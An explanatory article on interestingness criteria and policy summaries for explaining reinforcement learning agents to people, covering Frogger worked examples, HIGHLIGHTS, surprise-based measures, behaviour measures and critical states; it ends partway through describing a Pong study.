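# Interestingness criteria for explaining reinforcement learning behaviour to people

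## Reinforcement learning agents and the problem of choosing what to show

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number as its reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring in more reward in the long run. Such agents play video games and control robots. A single run can contain thousands of actions, but a person deciding whether to rely on the agent can look at only a few of them. Interestingness criteria are rules for choosing which moments, patterns or comparisons to show that person. Sequeira and Gervasio, two researchers at SRI International, a research institute in California, introduced the term to the field. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) sets out a full method under that name, following a shorter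 workshop version in 2019.

### A small game

Sequeira and Gervasio tested their method on Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. A simplified version is enough to introduce the basic concepts. The frog stands on a grassy bank, with a log floating straight ahead and a lilypad beyond it. At each time-step the frog can move north, south, east or west. It receives the same rewards that Sequeira and Gervasio used, which are −1 for every time-step, −200 for dying and 5,000 for reaching a lilypad. The run ends when the frog reaches the lilypad or dies.

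A state is the situation at one time-step, as the agent represents it. The two states that matter in this game are "bank", with the log straight ahead, and "log", with the lilypad straight ahead. A policy is the agent's learned rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy for this game is to go north in both.

Many agents arrive at a policy by estimating two quantities. The action value, Q(s,a), is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later rewards discounted. The value, V(s), is the total it expects from state s onwards, which for an agent that always takes its best action equals the largest Q(s,a) available there. Under the best possible policy, the action values satisfy a recursive equation:

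$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

Here r is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The maximum is over the actions b available to the agent in the next state, so an action's value depends on the values of the actions that can follow it.

The numbers are easiest to fill in by working backwards from the end, here with γ = 0.9. From the log, a hop north earns 5,000 for the lilypad and −1 for the time-step, and nothing follows, so Q(log, north) = 4,999. A jump sideways into the water gives −201. The value of the state is the higher of the two, so V(log) = 4,999. From the bank, one step earlier, a hop north earns only −1 but lands the frog on the log, so Q(bank, north) = −1 + 0.9 × 4,999 = 4,498.1. A step east along the grass also earns −1 but leaves the frog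 in effectively the same position, with a log still ahead, so Q(bank, east) = −1 + 0.9 × 4,498.1, or about 4,047. The value of going north is higher by roughly 451 because going east wastes a time-step.

These calculations assume that every hop succeeds. If the frog missed the log and drowned one time in five, the expected immediate reward for hopping north would drop to −41, the discounted value of later rewards would drop to 0.9 × 0.8 × 4,999, and Q(bank, north) would be about 3,558.

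An agent usually starts without information about the probabilities or rewards. Sequeira and Gervasio's agents use Q-learning, which estimates Q from samples. Each time-step yields a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the algorithm uses these to move its estimate of Q for that state and action slightly towards the right-hand side of the equation.

### What a trained policy leaves out

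After training, the agent on the bank compares four numbers, none of which refers to the lilypad, and moves north. The equation combines the prize, the time-step penalties and the discount into a single number, 4,498.1. These components can't be recovered from that number alone, because a prize of about 4,499 only one hop away would produce the same result. A policy therefore specifies an action for every state but includes no reasons for those actions.

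The rewards are not much help in choosing what to show. In the trace, the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run, the hop onto the log carries a reward of −1, the same as a pointless step east. The reward of 5,000 arrives one time-step later, and in the full game, where the frog must first cross a road, it arrives many time-steps after the moves that made it possible. Learning passes the reward back to earlier actions a little at a time. In the plainest form of Q-learning, the first successful crossing raises only Q(log, north), and the agent has to hop from bank to log again before any of the reward reaches Q(bank, north). By the time the estimates settle, the agent has no record of how they came about. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that an important action may have no positive reward attached to it. They add that a trained agent cannot identify the goal it is pursuing,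 point to the situations that were hard to learn, or summarise its own strategy.

People need some of this information before they hand over a task. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) describes three situations where they need it: choosing between interchangeable agents, working alongside an agent (such as a surgeon with a surgical robot), and deciding how much autonomy to grant. In each, people need to understand the agent's competence, meaning what it can and cannot do in its task and under which conditions.

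### The selection problem and its budget

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), the first paper to state the selection problem formally, gives two reasons why simply watching an agent at work is a poor way to understand it. Much of what an agent does is dull, as when a self-driving car sits in traffic for an hour. Long recordings also take time to watch, so viewers give up or stop paying attention and may miss the moments that matter. Sports scouts have the same problem with players and solve it with highlight reels.

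Amir and Amir define the problem as choosing, from traces of an agent, a set of trajectories T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩, where each trajectory consists of l consecutive states and the actions the agent took in them. The budget k limits the time and mental effort needed to view the summary. They use trajectories instead of single states because a single state rarely means much without context, just as one second of driving reveals very little about a driver.

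This formulation does not specify what makes one set of clips better than another. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a paper on comparing two agents, adds an importance function that scores each state-action pair. The summary is then the set of k trajectories that maximises this function. Any interestingness criterion that scores single moments can serve as the importance function, and most of the disagreement in this field is over which function to use. Amir and Amir chose state importance, the difference between the agent's values for its best and worst actions.

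Sequeira and Gervasio let the budget suit the application. It can be a maximum video length, a number of time-steps or a number of highlights, their word for short clips around a selected moment. Each highlight in their summaries ran for 21 time-steps, about five seconds, with ten time-steps on either side of the moment of interest. Amir and colleagues also allow the reverse problem, which is to find the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as coverage of the state space.

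Their study also shows how little such a budget covers. Most of their summaries contained four highlights, or 84 time-steps, drawn from 2,000 test games per agent. Their best-performing agent's games lasted 288 time-steps on average, or about 576,000 in total. A four-highlight summary of that agent therefore showed about 0.015 per cent of its recorded behaviour, or 20 seconds out of some 38 hours. A 21-step clip could begin at roughly 536,000 points in those games, and there are more than 10²¹ ways to pick four such clips.

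Counting time-steps exaggerates the loss, because situations repeat. The Frogger agents described each state with four features, one per direction, each with six possible values, which gives at most 1,296 states. Eighty-four time-steps could cover up to 6 per cent of them. But the state space was deliberately kept small. Amir and colleagues point to autonomous vehicles, whose decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and a stream of sensor data, and whose possible states include many that even an experienced driver will never have met or considered.

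A summary favours some behaviour over the rest even when nobody deliberately chooses what to show. Amir and Amir used two simple selection procedures as baselines. Showing the first k clips, which amounts to watching until time runs out, favours whatever happens early in a run, while drawing clips at random favours the states that the agent meets most often.

The problem also arises when the viewer is not human. *HuGo* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes control code for humanoid robots, then revises it after reviewing a simulated run. A run lasts thousands of time-steps and has far more video frames than the model can take in at once, so for each run and policy the system generates a function that picks out key frames and adds a summary of at most 200 words. Where it can, the system uses the first failed run, on the grounds that failures give direct evidence of flaws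 in the code. This criterion is sensible for a viewer who has to repair the code, but it would be a poor one for someone who wants to know how often the robot succeeds, since the feedback rests on a single run and leaves out the success rate.

Sequeira and Gervasio took the word "interestingness" from association rule mining, the search for if-then patterns in large databases. Analysts in that field also had more output than anyone could read. *Unexpectedness as a Measure of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery* (Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin, 1997) cites a program that produced over 20,000 rules, most of them uninformative, from about 30,000 census records.

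In reinforcement learning, an interestingness element is a property, computed from the agent's experience, that marks a moment or pattern as potentially worth showing. One example is a state the agent has rarely visited.

### Explaining one decision, summarising a whole policy

Choosing clips helps explain how an agent behaves in general, whereas most people associate explanation with single decisions. If someone asks why the frog hopped north from the bank, a good answer concerns only that state: the log leads to a lilypad, and a step east would have wasted a time-step. An explanation of how the frog plays has to cover its behaviour on the road and the river, with logs close by and with none in reach.

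Researchers call the first sort of account local and the second global, and *TREX* (2026) still divides the field this way. *STACHE* (2025) gives examples of both. Local methods include saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence the agent's choice, and counterfactuals, which describe how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to act otherwise. Global methods include converting a policy into a decision tree or a short readable program. Policy summaries are also global, but they convey the policy through examples of behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts these summaries in their own category, with one branch for sequences of behaviour and another for sets of critical states, where the choice of action matters much more than usual.

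Local explanations and summaries also differ in timing. Amir and colleagues observe that most work on explaining agents explains a decision after the agent has made it, whereas a summary prepares the user in advance. In their medical example, a local explanation says why an agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. A summary shows patients in a range of conditions and the treatment the agent would give each one. A doctor might well want both, and Amir and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines them. A summary algorithm selects the states, and reward decomposition explains the agent's choice in each by splitting an action's value into the contributions of different kinds of reward.

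It is harder to show that a summary is faithful to the policy than to show that a local explanation is. Local methods can sometimes be exact. In environments that are simple enough, *STACHE* searches all the relevant variations of a state and so reports exactly what the policy does there. A summary built from a few traces has no comparable guarantee. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticises methods that cluster an agent's behaviour into a few abstract states or landmarks because they often start from a limited set of trajectories and typically lack any formal check on whether the result matches the agent's real decision-making or extends to new situations. The same criticism largely applies to video clips, since a few accurate recordings can still give a misleading picture when shown together.

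Sequeira and Gervasio state that their interestingness elements and video summaries are not explanations. They say the summaries let users interpret an agent's behaviour by observing relevant interactions. The analysis does not directly identify what went wrong in training or prescribe a repair. A viewer who sees a clip of the frog drowning in the river must work out whether the cause was poor eyesight, a badly chosen reward or bad luck. Viewers also generalise from the clips to situations they have not seen, and Sequeira and Gervasio warn that this can give them a wrong idea of how well the agent performs overall.

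## What makes behaviour worth explaining to an observer

Whether a moment belongs in a summary depends on the viewer as well as the agent. A viewer who already expected the frog to hop onto a log learns nothing from a clip of it doing so. Researchers have proposed five main grounds for explaining a piece of behaviour: it surprises the observer, it is abnormal, it departs from an alternative the observer expected, it bears on a decision the observer has to make, or it reveals a limit of the agent. These grounds often coincide, and a frog that drowns after a hundred safe crossings probably meets all five. When they don't coincide, a rule that selects moments on one ground will miss moments that matter on another.

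### Contrast, abnormality and surprise

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review that drew on more than 250 social science publications, Tim Miller complained that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. One of the review's main findings is that people ask contrastive questions. Someone who asks why event P happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than some other event Q, which Miller calls the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken, yet it determines the answer. If a viewer expected the frog on the bank to step east, the useful reply is that a step east wastes a time-step, but if the viewer expected it to turn back towards the road, the reply has to mention traffic.

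State importance, Amir and Amir's criterion, also compares two actions, but its foil is the action the agent rates worst. That may not be the alternative observers have in mind. For example, few people watching the frog ride a log wonder why it didn't jump into the water.

Miller also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a long chain, taking the listener's beliefs into account. *Selective Explanations* (2023) lists abnormality among the most common criteria for this choice, along with relevance and changeability (roughly, whether someone could alter the cause). According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), an event that seems abnormal leads people to ask why the normal one didn't happen, so the normal event serves as the foil for the explanation. Breaking a social or ethical norm can also make an event abnormal. A delivery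 robot that pushes through a queue at every stop is behaving abnormally in this sense, but infrequency and uncertainty, two common computed proxies for abnormality, would both fail to detect this.

Miller's review focuses on everyday explanations of particular events, so applying its findings to a summary of a whole policy is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) argue in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that curiosity drives people to seek explanations, and that novelty, surprise and incongruity trigger curiosity by exposing a gap in what a person knows. Violated expectations also trigger it, because the person is confused by an event they thought they would understand. They propose a checklist that asks users why they wanted an explanation. Only one of its six options mentions surprise. The others include wanting to know what the system will do next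 and wanting to check that they understand it correctly.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) drew on this account in *IXDRL*, which extends their method to agents that use neural networks. They write that their measures provide targets of curiosity, and that a measure's value might prompt a person to investigate the policy further. But they compute every measure from information about the agent, not the person.

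### A study of household robots

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked people when they would want a robot to explain itself. The 33 participants were students, doctoral researchers and faculty, and 70 per cent were aged 25 to 34. Each saw a picture of a robot in a kitchen and read at least three of six short scenarios. Every scenario described a household task and an action that people would probably not expect. In the paper's running example, a user asks the robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table where the cups are, but it goes to the dishwasher first without them.

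For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no to whether they wanted an explanation. Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). This figure is an odds ratio from a logistic regression, though Wang and colleagues call it a positive correlation. If the regression used the ratings as recorded, the fitted model gives a 42 per cent chance that someone who is "not at all surprised" wants an explanation, rising to 89 per cent at the midpoint of the scale and 99 per cent at the top. Surprise strongly predicted wanting an explanation, but a good share of unsurprised people wanted one too.

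Participants also rated the usefulness of six possible explanations for each action.

| What the explanation contained | Mean usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors plus a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Extensive current beliefs of the robot | 3.88 |
| Extensive current intentions of the robot | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The specific action | 1.53 |

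For the dishwasher, the key contextual factor is that the door is closed and the robot plans to open it. The goal probably scored badly because the user had set it and already knew it. These ratings are awkward for video summaries, because a highlight shows the action clearly but the viewer has to notice the closed door unaided.

The study is limited because participants read about a robot but never watched one. Every scenario also contained an odd action, so the results provide little evidence about routine behaviour. Each participant gave several responses, but the regression has no term for the individual participant, so the true confidence interval is probably wider.

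Wang and colleagues turned the result into an algorithm for detecting surprising actions. For each action a, the robot keeps a set N(a) of actions that the user expects to follow it. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks every pair of consecutive actions. If the second action is missing from the set for the first, the robot marks it for explanation and adds it to the set, so the same pair does not trigger another explanation. A robot that starts with empty sets explains each new pair once. Designers can prevent explanations of common pairs, such as opening a door and moving through it, by adding them to the sets at the start. The robot can also keep separate sets for separate users, since a housemate might need an explanation when it heads to the kitchen, but the person who ordered it to clean there does not.

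The algorithm takes little compute and represents the observer, though crudely. Its main weakness is that it ignores the situation. Suppose the frog hops north and then south to avoid a car, and the algorithm explains the retreat. South now belongs to N(north), so the algorithm would not explain a later retreat into the path of a truck. Wang and colleagues built a simulated prototype and left tests with real robots and a broader range of users to future work.

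### Failures, decisions and limits

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) separated mistakes from actions that were unexpected but not wrong, whereas the household study treated all unexpected actions alike. They also used Frogger, and trained a neural network on spoken commentary from 60 players to produce a plausible human reason for each move, which was not necessarily the agent's own. In their second study, 65 people compared short rationales about the frog's immediate surroundings with longer ones that covered the whole board.

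Participants then imagined a companion robot that had just made a mistake, and 46 preferred the longer style while 17 preferred the shorter. For a robot that had done something unexpected but not wrong, the split was 45 to 18. Participants gave different reasons for the two cases in their written comments. After a failure, they wanted to find and fix the faulty step, whereas after a harmless surprise they wanted to see the situation from the robot's perspective and understand why their expectation had been wrong. These comments are about an imagined robot, so they are suggestive at best, but they imply that a clip of a failure should start early enough to include the faulty step, which may come well before the visible accident.

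When observers want to fix something, behaviour interests them because they have a decision to make. Sequeira and Gervasio wanted their summaries to help people decide when an agent needs adjustment, and their later work adds decisions about when to delegate a task and when to intervene. These decisions often depend on the agent's limits, which an observer may be unable to notice. For example, a frog that has almost never met a particular arrangement of cars may cross between them without visible hesitation, so the viewer sees nothing odd to ask about.

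### Objective and subjective interestingness

*On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery* (Silberschatz and Tuzhilin, 1995) distinguishes objective from subjective interestingness, a distinction still used in data mining. Objective interestingness depends only on a pattern and the data behind it, while subjective interestingness also depends on the person looking at the pattern. For example, signs of insider trading matter a great deal to a financial regulator and very little to most other people.

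Silberschatz and Tuzhilin gave two subjective reasons for interest, unexpectedness and actionability, and argued that neither implies the other. Their examples come from student evaluations of university courses. If only 8 per cent of students respond when 60 to 90 per cent is normal, the head of department will be surprised but can do nothing about it. If a well-regarded professor gets good ratings again, nobody is surprised, but the head can now nominate that professor for a teaching award.

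They measured unexpectedness by how far a pattern shifts what a person believes. Let P(α | ξ) be the person's confidence in a belief α given earlier evidence ξ, and let P(α | p, ξ) be their confidence after seeing pattern p, updated by Bayes' rule. The interestingness of p relative to a set of beliefs B is:

$$I(p,B)=\sum_{\alpha\in B}\frac{\lvert P(\alpha\mid p,\xi)-P(\alpha\mid \xi)\rvert}{P(\alpha\mid \xi)}$$

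This covers only soft beliefs, which a person is willing to revise. A pattern that contradicts a hard belief is always interesting because it means the data are wrong. An example is a course with more respondents than registered students.

Geng and Hamilton (2006) later surveyed the field in *Interestingness measures for data mining*. A University of Regina web page based on the survey sorts nine criteria into three classes. Conciseness, generality, reliability, peculiarity and diversity are objective. Novelty and surprisingness are subjective. Utility and actionability are semantics-based, meaning they depend on the user's goals. According to the page, no known data-mining system represents everything a user knows, so none can measure novelty directly. Some systems approximate the user's knowledge with the patterns they have already discovered. Scoring a moment by how unfamiliar it is to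 the agent similarly substitutes the agent's experience for the viewer's.

### Two moves in Frogger

Two invented moves show what that substitution costs. In the first, the grassy bank is three rows deep and the frog stands in the middle row. A log will arrive in time for its fourth move. Whichever way the frog goes first, it can be at the water's edge by then, so all four actions have the same value:

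$$-1-0.9-0.81+0.729\times 4{,}498.1\approx 3{,}276$$

The agent always breaks the tie by moving south. It has done so in thousands of games, and it accurately predicts what follows. State importance is zero, the state is common and the prediction error is negligible, so a score based on any of these would rank the moment near the bottom.

Suppose a viewer is 90 per cent sure that the frog heads for the river whenever it safely can. The viewer then sees the frog retreat from the river, which they think has a 5 per cent chance of happening if their belief is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. By Bayes' rule, their confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.53. The interestingness score is (0.90 − 0.53) / 0.90, or about 0.41.

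The second move is on the road, with cars to the south, east and west and a clear lane to the north. The agent encountered this arrangement only once in training and still estimates the value of going north at 500. It hops north and reaches a state worth 3,000. The reward plus the discounted value of the new state is −1 + 0.9 × 3,000 = 2,699, so the estimate was 2,199 too low. A score based on rarity or prediction error would rank this moment near the top, but the viewer sees a frog move forward into the only empty space. Under the same assumptions as before, confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.93 and the interestingness score is about 0.04, a tenth of the score for the retreat.

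The scores would differ again for another viewer. If an engineer were 99 per cent sure that the agent breaks ties by going south, and a retreat had a one-in-four chance under any other rule, the retreat would be almost worthless to that engineer, with a score below 0.01. A score computed from the agent alone is the same for both viewers, so it cannot measure surprise.

The second clip may still be the better one to show. It reveals that the agent has almost no experience of being boxed in by traffic. This matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent, and the viewer would never have thought to ask about it. The retreat is surprising but harmless. Scores computed from the agent are better suited to finding its limits than to predicting what people will be curious about, and a summary chosen only for surprise would include some trivia.

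*Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest* (Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken, 2005) tested whether objective scores used in data mining can stand in for human judgements of interest. It compared 11 scores on eight data sets, each with one expert user who rated nine rules from 1 (already known) to 3 (truly novel). The scores correlated strongly with the ratings, at 0.6 or better in the right direction, in 31 of the 88 combinations of score and data set. Three data sets about university students and applicants accounted for 26 of those 31. In each of the other five data sets, only one score correlated strongly, and which score it was usually differed between data sets. The score with the worst average result was designed to estimate surprise from the data alone.

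With one expert and nine rules per data set, the individual correlations are unreliable. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, and it suggests that an objective score that works in one domain may fail in another. This result does not automatically carry over to reinforcement learning, where the items are clips of behaviour and the viewers are often novices, but there is little reason to assume the problem is easier there.

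### Mismatch with the observer's model

Researchers in automated planning start from the observer's expectations. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) distinguish the agent's actual goals and capabilities from the observer's model of them. Behaviour needs explaining when it doesn't fit the observer's model, even if it isn't wrong. In their example, an optimal chess move baffles everyone watching when a toddler plays it, but would need no explanation from a grandmaster.

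On this view, an explanation corrects the observer's model of the agent, so the observer needs less explanation as that model becomes more accurate. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of long-time collaborators who can work together almost without words. The household robot's growing sets of expected actions are a simple version of the same idea. This means that no fixed ranking of moments for a summary stays right for long. Once a viewer has seen the frog retreat and understood why, a second clip of a retreat adds little, however highly it was first ranked. Updating the ranking as the viewer learns requires a computational model of the observer, which some selection methods try to provide.

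Sreedharan and colleagues add that trust also reduces requests for explanation, since people often let puzzling behaviour pass from someone they trust. This makes it harder to measure alignment by counting questions, because a user who has stopped asking may understand the agent well or may trust it too much. A mismatch can also go unnoticed when the user's prediction is correct. The viewer of the boxed-in frog predicted the right move but wrongly assumed that the situation was familiar to the agent.

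### Behaviour as a pattern across runs

The accounts so far mostly concern single events, but some behaviour is strange only in aggregate. *BXRL* (short for behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning; Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10 per cent of queries. No single recommendation of the song calls for an explanation, so a criterion that scores moments one at a time would miss the pattern.

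Rachum and colleagues therefore define the behaviour to be explained as a property of the whole policy. A behaviour measure is any function

$$m:\Pi\to\mathbb{R}$$

where Π is the set of possible policies, and a higher number means that the policy exhibits the behaviour more strongly. They want the definition to capture four properties: a behaviour consists of actions the agent tends to choose, recurs across runs, comes in degrees, and applies only within a certain scope. For the frog, m could be the average probability of stepping south over all the states on the grass where the four actions are tied. The agent described above would score 1, the maximum, although state importance was zero each time it retreated.

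The definition also lets the user specify the foil explicitly. To ask why the agent prefers one action to another, the user sets m to the difference between the two actions' probabilities in a given situation and asks why m is high.

Sequeira and Gervasio's method uses interestingness criteria to search an agent's experience for things a person might want to see, whereas Rachum and colleagues let the user specify the pattern and leave policy summaries out of scope. Letting the user choose avoids having to guess their interests, and it also handles behaviour that is routine for the agent but alarming to people. In Rachum and colleagues' driving simulation, the agent first learned to avoid collisions but later began to have more of them, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties. They captured this with a measure based on six hand-picked situations in which the agent's action led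 to a crash within two time-steps.

The proposal is still a problem statement, since Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could explain a behaviour measure but implement none of them. Choosing the situations is also difficult. For example, a measure of overtaking based only on situations with a car 20 metres ahead would be misleadingly low for an agent that changes lanes at 10 metres. The user also has to suspect the behaviour before measuring it, so an operator who has never noticed how often the song comes up has no reason to write a function that counts it.

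## Choosing moments where a wrong action would be costly

A user with no particular behaviour in mind needs a rule for searching an agent's runs automatically. One simple rule is to select moments where a wrong action would have serious consequences. An agent that has learned action values already has the estimates needed to apply this rule, including those for actions it never takes.

### State importance

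To calculate state importance, Amir and Amir look at the set A of actions available to the agent and subtract the value of the worst from the value of the best:

$$I(s)=\max_{a\in A} Q(s,a)-\min_{a\in A} Q(s,a)$$

In the small Frogger game, being on the log scores 4,999 − (−201) = 5,200, because a sideways jump drowns the frog. On the bank, hopping north and stepping east differ in value by only about 451. The formula measures the loss from a single wrong action, since action values assume that the agent follows its policy afterwards.

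*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* traces the measure to Clouse (1996), who used it to estimate how confident a learning agent was. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) used it instead to measure the importance of a state. They studied a trained agent that could advise a student agent only a limited number of times, and one of their methods saved the advice for states whose importance passed a threshold. They argued that the gap, when calculated from the teacher's fully learned values, indicates how much the choice of action matters. Amir and Amir replaced the student with a human viewer. If the agent is still poorly trained, the same formula may reflect its confidence more than the danger of a wrong action.

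### The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, builds its summary while the agent plays. It keeps a priority queue of up to k clips ordered by importance, a rolling list of the last l states and actions, and a counter that enforces a minimum gap between clips. At each time-step:

1. The agent acts. The algorithm adds the state and action to the rolling list and drops the oldest entry if the list is full.
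2. It lowers the counter by one, unless the counter is already at zero, and calculates I(s).
3. If a set number of time-steps has passed since it last selected a state, it copies the rolling list into that state's clip. The delay allows the clip to show what happened next.
4. If the counter is at zero, the current state can enter the queue. It does so if the queue has room or if I(s) exceeds the lowest importance in the queue, in which case it replaces the lowest-ranked clip.
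5. After a state enters, the counter goes back up to the minimum gap.

Amir and Amir ran this method for 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man, with five clips of 40 states each and a minimum gap of 50 states. Each clip contained the selected state, the 29 states before it and the ten after it.

Selecting clips during play saves time and memory, but it can miss the most important moment. Suppose importance climbs steadily as a ghost approaches. The algorithm selects the first state that is more important than the lowest-ranked clip in the queue, then ignores the next 49 states. If the peak comes 20 states later, the clip ends before reaching it. This may matter little in practice, because fifty games provide many other chances. An offline version could rank every recorded state before choosing any. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) adapted the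 algorithm to work offline and applied it to agents that use neural networks.

### Three ways to measure the gap

Later researchers kept the idea of a value gap but changed what they compared the best action with. This can change which moments a viewer sees. For example, the four actions in state A might have values of 50, 48, 47 and 45, while those in state B have values of 40, 38, −150 and 35.

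| Measure | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 5 | 190 |
| Best minus mean | 2.5 | 49.25 |
| Best minus second best | 2 | 2 |

Amir and Amir's measure, best minus worst, is the most value the agent could lose through a single wrong action. Best minus mean is the expected loss from picking an action at random. Both rank B far above A because one of B's actions is disastrous. Best minus second best is the value lost through the mildest mistake, so it is large only when every alternative is much worse than the best action. It ranks A and B equally because in both, the second-best action is almost as good as the best.

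*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* used two of these measures. For a highway driving simulation, it used best minus worst. For Pac-Man, it followed Huber and colleagues in using best minus second best, because several of the nine actions in that version of the game are redundant. The game converts a diagonal move into a move in one of the four main directions. The agents often ignored the redundant actions and always gave them low values, so best minus worst would have compared the chosen move with one of them.

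### Testing HIGHLIGHTS with people

Amir and Amir's first experiment tested whether viewers could use the clips to pick the better of two agents. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. The 40 participants, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, first had to pass a quiz on the rules. They then watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose which agent should play for them. Each correct choice earned them ten cents.

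Every participant compared all three pairs of agents using three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, the first five clips from the agent's play, and five clips drawn at random. The odds of choosing the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If participants were right half the time with the other summary, these ratios would make them right about 92 and 70 per cent of the time, respectively, with HIGHLIGHTS.

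The comparison with random clips is the more demanding test, and the effect was small by Amir and Amir's own scale. It was statistically significant only for the pair of 400-game and 2,000-game agents. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weakest agents were too similar for any summary to distinguish, while the weakest and strongest differed so much that random clips were enough. When they pooled these results with a second experiment's, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs.

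The first clips were especially misleading for the easiest pair. The strongest agent took more risks early in the game, and participants often saw this as a weakness. One participant wrote that the agent's risky turns would end its game before the weaker agent's.

Participants also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 7, and confidence did not track accuracy. For the pair where HIGHLIGHTS significantly improved accuracy over random clips, confidence did not differ. In the other comparisons, confidence was significantly higher once for each method, although accuracy did not differ. Amir and Amir suspect that people judge a short summary to be sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. If so, users' own judgments are a poor measure of whether a summary is adequate.

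In a separate task, participants compared two summaries of the same agent and rated which was more helpful. They significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS only for the strongest agent. The experiment can't separate two possible reasons for this. One is that the strongest agent had more skills to show, such as luring ghosts and then eating them. The other is that the weaker agents had less accurate action values, which would have made their importance scores less useful.

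Later results are mixed. Huber and colleagues found that summaries of important states worked better than summaries of frequently visited ones, both for comparing Pac-Man agents and for describing an agent's strategy, although they used a variant of the algorithm that also avoids similar clips. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* asked people to work out what each agent valued most. Among participants who saw only videos, important states helped in Pac-Man but made no significant difference in highway driving. The paper suggests that behaviour on the highway varied too little, but the two studies also measured importance differently, which may partly explain the mixed results.

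### Critical states and when to take control

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot at all and, if so, when to take over from it. They proposed showing users the states that the robot's policy treats as critical, and gave two definitions. The first uses the policy's probabilities:

$$C_\pi=\{s \mid H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))<t\}$$

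Here π(·|s) is the set of probabilities with which the policy picks each action in state s, H is their entropy, and t is a threshold. Entropy is low when the policy strongly prefers a few actions. The second definition uses action values:

$$C_\pi=\Big\{s \;\Big|\; \max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t\Big\}$$

where |A| is the number of actions. This is the best-minus-mean measure with a cut-off, so the number of critical states varies with the policy and the threshold, whereas HIGHLIGHTS fills a fixed budget.

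The entropy definition only works if the policy acts randomly when the choice doesn't matter. Ordinary training can produce a policy that always takes a single action, in which case entropy is zero everywhere and every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents to maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

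The weight α sets how much the objective favours randomness relative to reward. Even then, they found the value-based definition more reliable, because a policy can learn to collect the entropy bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment.

Entropy is also insensitive to how bad a disastrous action is. Suppose a policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/10). On a scale where 1 means that all actions are equally likely, entropy is 0.99 in state A and 0.78 in state B, so entropy correctly ranks B as more critical. But the policy almost never takes B's disastrous action, so lowering that action's value from −150 to −1,500 would leave the entropy practically unchanged.

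Researchers still use entropy when they have no action values, as *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) does. It selects examples that start in high-scoring states. The paper describes its score as negative entropy, but the printed formula is ordinary entropy, which is highest when the policy has no preference, so code that followed the formula would pick the least critical states.

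#### The Pong study

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to errors in a set of critical states. They used Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and built the sets by hand so that each contained at most one error. The 72 participants, an average of 12 per condition, saw one of the following:

- a correct set
- a set with a critical state missing (a false negative)
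- a set that included a state where the action hardly matters (a false positive, in a weak and a strong version)
- a set in which the policy took the wrong action in a critical state
- no states at all, only the statement that the policy wins 95 per cent of games

Participants then looked at six game situations and said whether they would take control in each. Before seeing the policy, they had agreed that only the two with the ball close to their own paddle were critical.

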